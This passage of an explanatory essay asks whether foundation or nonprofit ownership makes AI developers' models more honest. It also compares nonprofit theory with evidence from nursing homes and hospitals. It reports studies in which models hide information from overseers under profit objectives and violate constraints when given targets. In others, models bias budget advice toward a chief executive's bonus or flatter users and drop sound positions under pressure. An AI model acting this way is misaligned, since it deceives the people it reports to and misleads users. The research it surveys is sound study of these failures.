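| Objective in the prompt | Change in permissive answers (points) |
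|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Alignment with stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety alone | +0.6 |

The safety objective had essentially no effect, so not every extra objective makes a model more permissive. The paper concludes that the direction of the objective matters and that the models were not simply obeying orders, because if they were, an equally forceful safety order should also have changed their answers.

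But profit does not seem to be essential either. The phrase "sound business judgment" had almost the same effect as an explicit profit objective, although it does not necessarily imply putting profit first. Models may treat all business language as a request for profit, or they may take it to mean that a competent employee handles minor problems without bothering the board. In either case, a charity that told its assistant to maximise efficiency might receive as few warnings as a company that told its assistant to maximise profit.

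*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a model with a profit objective is pursuing profit. The researchers told an AI agent to maximise quarterly returns and varied whether hiding information would keep or forfeit the gains on a position. In one version of the test, the objective made Google's Gemma hide information 12 points more often when this kept the gains. If Gemma had been trying to make money, the objective should have made it hide information less often when this forfeited the gains. Instead, Gemma still hid information 3 points more often, and Qwen showed a similar pattern. The researchers call the comparison exploratory. Money may have had some influence, since the effect was smaller when hiding information forfeited the gains. But the words "maximise returns" may also have prompted the models to imitate a secretive trader,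 which would fit the travel-site experiment, where the size of the commission hardly mattered.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found that some agents behaved worse when they had a performance target than when they were explicitly told to break a rule. One suggested reason is that an explicit order triggers the model's training to refuse, while a target makes the same act look like a solution to a problem. A business could therefore get misleading reports from its model without anyone asking for them.

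### The chief executive's bonus

A company's managers can have interests that differ from its own. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, tested whether a model's advice depends on which of them it reports to. Eight models advised a fictional chemicals company on how much to spend on a project. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income, the profit from ordinary business, reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $9.84 million in half of the trials, enough for the bonus, and $9.77 million in the other half, where cutting a $75,000 research programme or an $80,000 marketing campaign would raise income above the target.

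The system prompt told the model that it reported to either the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Only the recipient of the advice varied, and every version included an instruction to be objective. The researchers measured the share of the budget that the model recommended cutting.

When the bonus was at risk, models cut an extra 8.1 percentage points of the budget if they reported to the chief executive, 4.3 points if they reported to the auditor and 3.5 points if they reported to the board. A narrowly missed target might justify some caution whoever the model reports to, so only the 3.8-point difference between the chief executive and the auditor counts as loyalty. The evidence from the 5,757 trials is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 8.6 points, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 13% of the time.

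As a check, some trials concerned a $75,000 machine. Accounting rules spread its cost over several years, so refusing to buy it would not have helped the chief executive reach the target. In these trials, the threat to the bonus had no detectable effect. The models were evidently responding to whether a cut would help reach the target.

A follow-up with four models gives stronger evidence of loyalty. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The threat to the bonus increased research cuts by 12.2 points when it was the chief executive's and by 4.2 points when it was the colleague's. In a third version, nobody received a bonus but the company would miss the forecast it had given its shareholders, and cuts rose by 13.6 points. The models were therefore at least as willing to cut research for the company's short-term forecast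 as for their supervisor's pay. Much of the apparent loyalty may be a readiness to meet any target in the documents, though this doesn't explain why the colleague's bonus had a smaller effect.

In another follow-up, the documents stated how much future value the company would lose by cutting the research. The gap between models reporting to the chief executive and those reporting to the auditor grew to 7.8 points, mainly because models reporting to the auditor became more reluctant to cut when the chief executive's bonus was at risk. Models reporting to the chief executive barely reacted to his bonus. The researchers excluded one model after seeing that its results pointed strongly the other way. With that model included, the gap was 4.2 points.

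Describing the bonus in the prompt as a conflict of interest that must not influence the advice reduced its effect in four models from 9.7 points to 1.9. Asking the model to identify conflicts for itself had an uncertain effect, and asking it to consider all stakeholders did not help. A company that has noticed the conflict can therefore easily add the instruction that worked, but the chief executive who benefits may be the person who decides what goes in the prompt.

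Susceptibility varied widely between models in both papers. The profit objective shifted OpenAI's o4-mini the most, by 20.7 points, but o4-mini did not react to the bonus in the main loyalty experiment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small Claude models showed little or no effect in the main experiments. Imas works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, but the earlier paper, which he did not write, has similar results for Google's model. Neither paper identifies what makes some models resistant.

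### From simulated buyers to real companies

Simulated shoppers may accept claims that real customers would check. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. They partly addressed this by asking 38 people to compare pitches from the original Llama and the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulation predicted. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. Nobody spent money or received a misdescribed product, and the campaign statements and posts were not tested on people. The e-book experiment on sponsored answers used real readers and real books, but its chatbots were instructed to persuade, not trained on sales.

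Few developers are known to train models directly on sales, though some come close. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta used the measured performance of real ads to train a model that writes them. In a large A/B test, a larger share of people clicked on ads from advertisers who used the model, but this does not show whether the ads were honest or misleading. *RELATE* (2026) presents a similar system whose reward includes the conversion rate, the share of people who buy something or take another step the advertiser wants. An experiment that trains a model on real purchases and then measures its truthfulness is still missing.

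Later work has paid least attention to how these results relate to corporate ownership. Putting a commercial goal in a prompt tests how a model interprets an instruction, but provides little evidence of how shareholders influence the people who train it. The goals in these experiments were those of fictional businesses that deployed the models. OpenAI's nonprofit already controlled the company when it released o4-mini, but this did not stop a customer's profit objective from affecting the model's behaviour.

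A developer can still limit what its customers do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on the election task through OpenAI's service for customers, OpenAI's checks rejected the job as unsafe but allowed training on the sales and social media tasks. A developer could also train its models to report risks whatever objective the customer sets, and the resistant models suggest this is possible. Whether it would be profitable depends on the customer. A board that wants to hear about accidents should prefer such a model, but the manager who chooses the software may find it inconvenient.

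## Comparisons across AI developers and in other industries

If control by a foundation or trust makes a developer less eager to please users, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should flatter people less than models from companies without one. Researchers have recently run the same tests on models from many developers, which allows a rough comparison. Economists have compared nonprofit and for-profit hospitals and nursing homes for much longer, and across thousands of organisations rather than a handful.

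### Sycophancy by developer

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models in 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. Another AI model played a user who sent five messages and kept pressing for a favoured answer, such as a justification for manipulating test data. A separate model scored the transcripts. A tested model failed if, for example, it dropped a well-founded position under pressure or drafted an email that claimed more than the evidence supported. The scores matched human ratings about as closely as the human raters matched one another.

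In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four chatbots in the apps the public uses. They used parts of *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues that measures how far a model goes to protect a user's self-image. The chatbots answered 1,000 posts by Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. An AI judge checked whether each answer validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's version of events. Klem and Peters also gave the chatbots both sides of 1,000 other quarrels and counted how often a chatbot told both sides that they were not to blame.

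In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) asked models to fill a gap in a short passage by choosing from five options. He ranked five developers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on 14 failings, including several kinds of sycophancy and overconfidence.

| Developer | Who controls it | Failures in Pulipaka and colleagues' test | Sycophantic answers in the app (Klem and Peters) | Average rank (Bosnjakovic) |
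|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors | 49% | 64% | 1.6 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | 27% (GPT-6 Astra), 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 82% | 2.3 |
| Google | Founders, through special shares | 64% | 57% | 3.8 |
| Meta | Its founder, through special shares | – | – | 4.5 |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | 26% | – | – |
| Mistral | Founders and investors | – | – | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek | Private owners | 42% | 61% | – |
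| Z.ai | Investors | 55% | – | – |
| Moonshot AI | Investors | 60% | – | – |

Only Bosnjakovic's ranking clearly favours the developers with a foundation or a trust. Some differences are sizeable. On moral sycophancy, for example, Meta's models averaged 2.03 on a five-point scale and Anthropic's 1.48. But if ownership had no effect and the five developers were ranked at random, Anthropic and OpenAI would still be the top two one time in ten. Testing for more failings doesn't solve this problem, because it adds no developers. One small Llama model also accounts for much of Meta's poor result, and Meta's larger Llama 3.3 did better than every Claude model at avoiding false balance between strong and weak arguments.

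In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, the three models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed 43.5% of the time on average, and the other five failed 49.5% of the time. The gap between OpenAI's own two models was much larger, at 26 points. Grok 4.6, whose developer gave up its benefit-corporation status and reportedly tried to maximise conversation time, had the lowest failure rate. Grok was direct, but in 110 further conversations that tested whether a model acknowledged what the user had confided, it failed 26% of the time, while no other model failed more than 5.5%. GPT-6 Astra did well on both tests.

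Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT, whose developer is controlled by a foundation, was the most sycophantic of the four chatbots in the app. It told both sides of a quarrel that they were blameless in 45% of cases, compared with 43% for DeepSeek, 38% for Claude and 21% for Gemini. This quarrel test is the most reliable part of the study because it doesn't need an AI judge. On the other measures, the judge agreed with the human annotators' shared verdict only 64% to 73% of the time.

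### Large differences under the same owner

Klem and Peters also sent the same questions through the APIs, the connections that software developers use to build on a model. Sycophancy was 18 percentage points higher in the app than through the API for both ChatGPT and Claude, 10 points higher for Gemini, and 8 points lower for DeepSeek. The same foundation or trust oversees both versions, so who controls the company can't explain the gap. Companies may give their consumer apps instructions that make them warmer, but the researchers could not see the instructions and did not test this explanation.

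Google's models differ from one another. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) counted how often 17 models reversed their stance. Google's Gemini models did so on 11% of topics and its Gemma models, which anyone can download, on 30%. OpenAI's rate was 12% and Mistral's 40%. More capable models tended to hold firm, so the figures may reflect the models' size more than their makers. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an independent audit of eight versions of Gemini, found clear differences between generations.

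A single instruction can affect model behaviour more than any of these factors. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, failure rates fell by between 24 and 57 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64% to 7%, but its rate of failing to acknowledge what users had confided rose from 5.5% to 42%. A second prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested without making them colder. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a developer under any kind of ownership could reduce flattery with little effort.

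The rankings also depend on what researchers count as sycophancy, so a company that wanted to advertise its honesty could probably find a test that ranks its model first. *ELEPHANT* found that GPT-4o was among the worst models and Gemini 1.5 Flash was the best, but an earlier benchmark, which measured agreement with users' factual claims, had ranked Gemini last. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic of ten models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three worst.

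### The companies test each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues at Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Claude overall. They found some sycophancy in every model from both companies except o3. Their praise for a competitor is credible because they had no commercial reason to give it. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, such as making drugs.

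OpenAI (2025) tested how often Claude models and its own o3 and o4-mini stated falsehoods when they could not look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and made more false statements. A user who wants to avoid errors would prefer Claude here, but one who wants an answer might not, so the two companies had balanced truthfulness and usefulness differently. These models are now old, and the test included no company without a foundation or a trust.

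These comparisons can't isolate the effect of ownership because there are so few developers and their customers differ so much. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. If shared worries about AI led both companies to adopt unusual structures and to train their models differently, the structures would seem to affect the models even if they had no effect. Comparing one company before and after a change of structure doesn't isolate the effect either. Bosnjakovic found that newer models were less sycophantic than older ones at four separate developers, so OpenAI's models might well have improved after its 2025 restructuring regardless of which structure it adopted.

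### Why a nonprofit might be easier to trust

Economic theory offers a reason to expect ownership to matter. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 theory of "contract failure" as the leading account of why nonprofits exist. Buyers sometimes can't tell whether they got what they paid for, so a seller can cut quality unnoticed. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the examples of nursing care and donations for famine relief abroad. Hansmann argued that buyers have more reason to trust a nonprofit, because the people who run it aren't allowed to pay themselves the money they save by cheating.

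Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, modelled this mathematically. In their model, even a completely selfish founder may choose to run a nonprofit. The following example simplifies their argument and uses invented numbers. An adviser can save $10 per customer by skipping a check the customer will never see, but skipping it would trouble her as much as losing $6. If she owns an ordinary company, she keeps the $10 and skips the check. If she runs a nonprofit, she can spend the $10 only on things like a nicer office, which she might value at 40 cents per dollar spent. She would then gain only $4 by cheating, so she does the check. In general, she cheats when *d* × *s* is greater than *b*, where *s* is the saving, *b* is her discomfort and *d* is what a dollar of surplus is worth to her.

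Customers who understand this will pay the nonprofit more. Suppose careful advice is worth $40 to them and costs $12 to give, while careless advice is worth $15 and costs $2. The nonprofit earns a surplus of $28, which is worth $11.20 to the adviser. The ordinary company earns $13, which is worth $7 to her after subtracting her discomfort. She is better off giving up her right to the profits because doing so persuades customers to trust her.

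Weak profit incentives also give a nonprofit less reason to keep its costs down, as SIOE, an association of economists who study institutions, points out in its account of the model. The nonprofit form is worthwhile only where hidden cuts in quality would do more damage than wasteful spending.

The theory seems to suit chatbots well. People who ask a chatbot whether a contract is fair usually don't know enough to judge the answer. Hansmann recommends the nonprofit form for such services. OpenAI was purely a nonprofit from 2015 to 2019, but it didn't have a chatbot to sell then.

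The argument is much weaker once investors and staff hold equity. If flattery that nobody notices raises OpenAI's value, about three-quarters of the gain goes to shareholders, who can eventually take it in cash. For an employee with shares, *d* is close to 1 on her share of the gain. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the limit on private gain applies to the body that oversees the business, but people who choose reward signals can own shares in the business.

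### Objections to the theory

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure explains why donors prefer nonprofits but not why customers would. A customer at least receives the service, unlike a donor to famine relief, who sees none of the food. A chatbot user is between the two, because she sees the answer but often can't tell whether it is true.

Repeat business may protect quality as nonprofit status does. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended Glaeser and Shleifer's model to repeated sales and found that for-profit status is preferable when a seller can sustain a reputation for quality. Many people use a chatbot every day, so its maker has a reputation to lose. However, poor quality harms a reputation only when customers notice it, and many people never discover that a chatbot has flattered them.

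*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It argues that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would each gain from cheating is the wrong method. The example above shows one way this comparison can mislead. A smaller gain prevents cheating only if it is too small to overcome the manager's reluctance. If the adviser minded skipping the check only as much as losing $3, she would cheat in the nonprofit too, because she would gain $4 by doing so.

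Nonprofit managers also have fewer people watching them. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, notes that they face no powerful shareholders or takeover threats, and that their boards seldom answer to anyone outside. He predicts that nonprofits will often come to resemble cooperatives run for their workers' benefit. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had enough power to force its board to take Altman back.

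### Nursing homes and hospitals

Health care provides the best evidence because patients often can't judge their treatment, and because nonprofit and for-profit providers do similar work in the same towns.

Nursing homes show the largest effects. In a 2009 *BMJ* review, Comondore and colleagues examined 82 studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit homes. All statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The other studies had mixed results. On average, nonprofit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure sores. But families choose the homes, so differences between residents may explain some of the gap.

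*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which usually borrow heavily to buy a business and aim to sell it at a profit within a few years. To separate the effect of ownership from differences between patients, the researchers used Medicare records and relied on people's tendency to choose a nearby home. How much closer a patient lives to a private equity home than to another home affects where she goes, but should not otherwise affect her health. They estimated that going to a private equity home raised short-stay patients' 90-day death rate by about 11%. Nurse staffing also fell. The private equity homes had attracted healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have hidden much of the harm.

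Most of the other homes in that study were also for-profit, so it measures the effect of a stronger profit motive, not of nonprofit status. However, Huang and Bowblis (2019) used the same distance method on long-stay residents in Ohio from 2005 to 2010 and found that private equity homes gave no worse care than other for-profit homes.

The differences between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals are much smaller. Devereaux and colleagues (2002) combined 15 studies covering more than 26,000 hospitals and 38 million patients. The risk of death was 2% higher in for-profit hospitals, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 3.8%. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that switched to for-profit status with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The hospitals that switched became more profitable, but the researchers detected no increase in deaths among their Medicare patients.

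Nonprofit hospitals don't always spend extra money on care. Glaeser and Shleifer cite research by Mark Duggan showing that nonprofit hospitals in California saved their windfalls from higher government payments.

*Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (Silverman and Skinner, 2004) is more relevant to truthfulness than studies of deaths and staffing, because it examines a form of misreporting. Medicare paid more for some kinds of lung infection than for others, so a hospital could earn more by recording a higher-paying kind. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of cases recorded that way rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit ones and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit status. This is good evidence that ownership can affect honesty when false statements are profitable and hard to check. But nonprofits also exaggerated more when they had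 many for-profit competitors nearby. If AI is similar, a developer's honesty could depend on its competitors as well as its charter.

### Companies that foundations control

OpenAI is more like the foundation-controlled companies common in Denmark, in which outside investors hold many of the shares, than like a nonprofit hospital or an ordinary company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, has about 28% of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes.

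Companies controlled by foundations seem to perform about as well financially as others. Thomsen and Rose (2004) compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those controlled by foundations did no worse. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) studied 113 foundation-controlled Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that they were more profitable where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. This is only a correlation, but it reflects poorly on OpenAI's structure, in which the foundation and the business have almost the same directors. Both studies measured financial performance, so they give no direct evidence about honesty.

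Novo Nordisk's record on honesty is mixed. In 2017 it agreed to pay more than $58 million to settle US government claims that its sales staff had misled doctors about the cancer risk of its diabetes drug Victoza. No court tested the claims. In 2023 the British drug industry's trade association suspended the company for two years after it sponsored weight-loss courses for health professionals without making its involvement clear. Control by a foundation did not prevent either case, though neither shows that Novo Nordisk was less honest than its competitors, many of which have paid far larger settlements.

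The Foundation can act forcefully. In October 2025, as Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the obesity drug market, the Foundation demanded a faster overhaul of the company's board than the directors would accept. The chairman and six other directors left, and the Foundation's chairman took over as the company's chairman. The Foundation had not replaced the board after the Victoza settlement or the British suspension.
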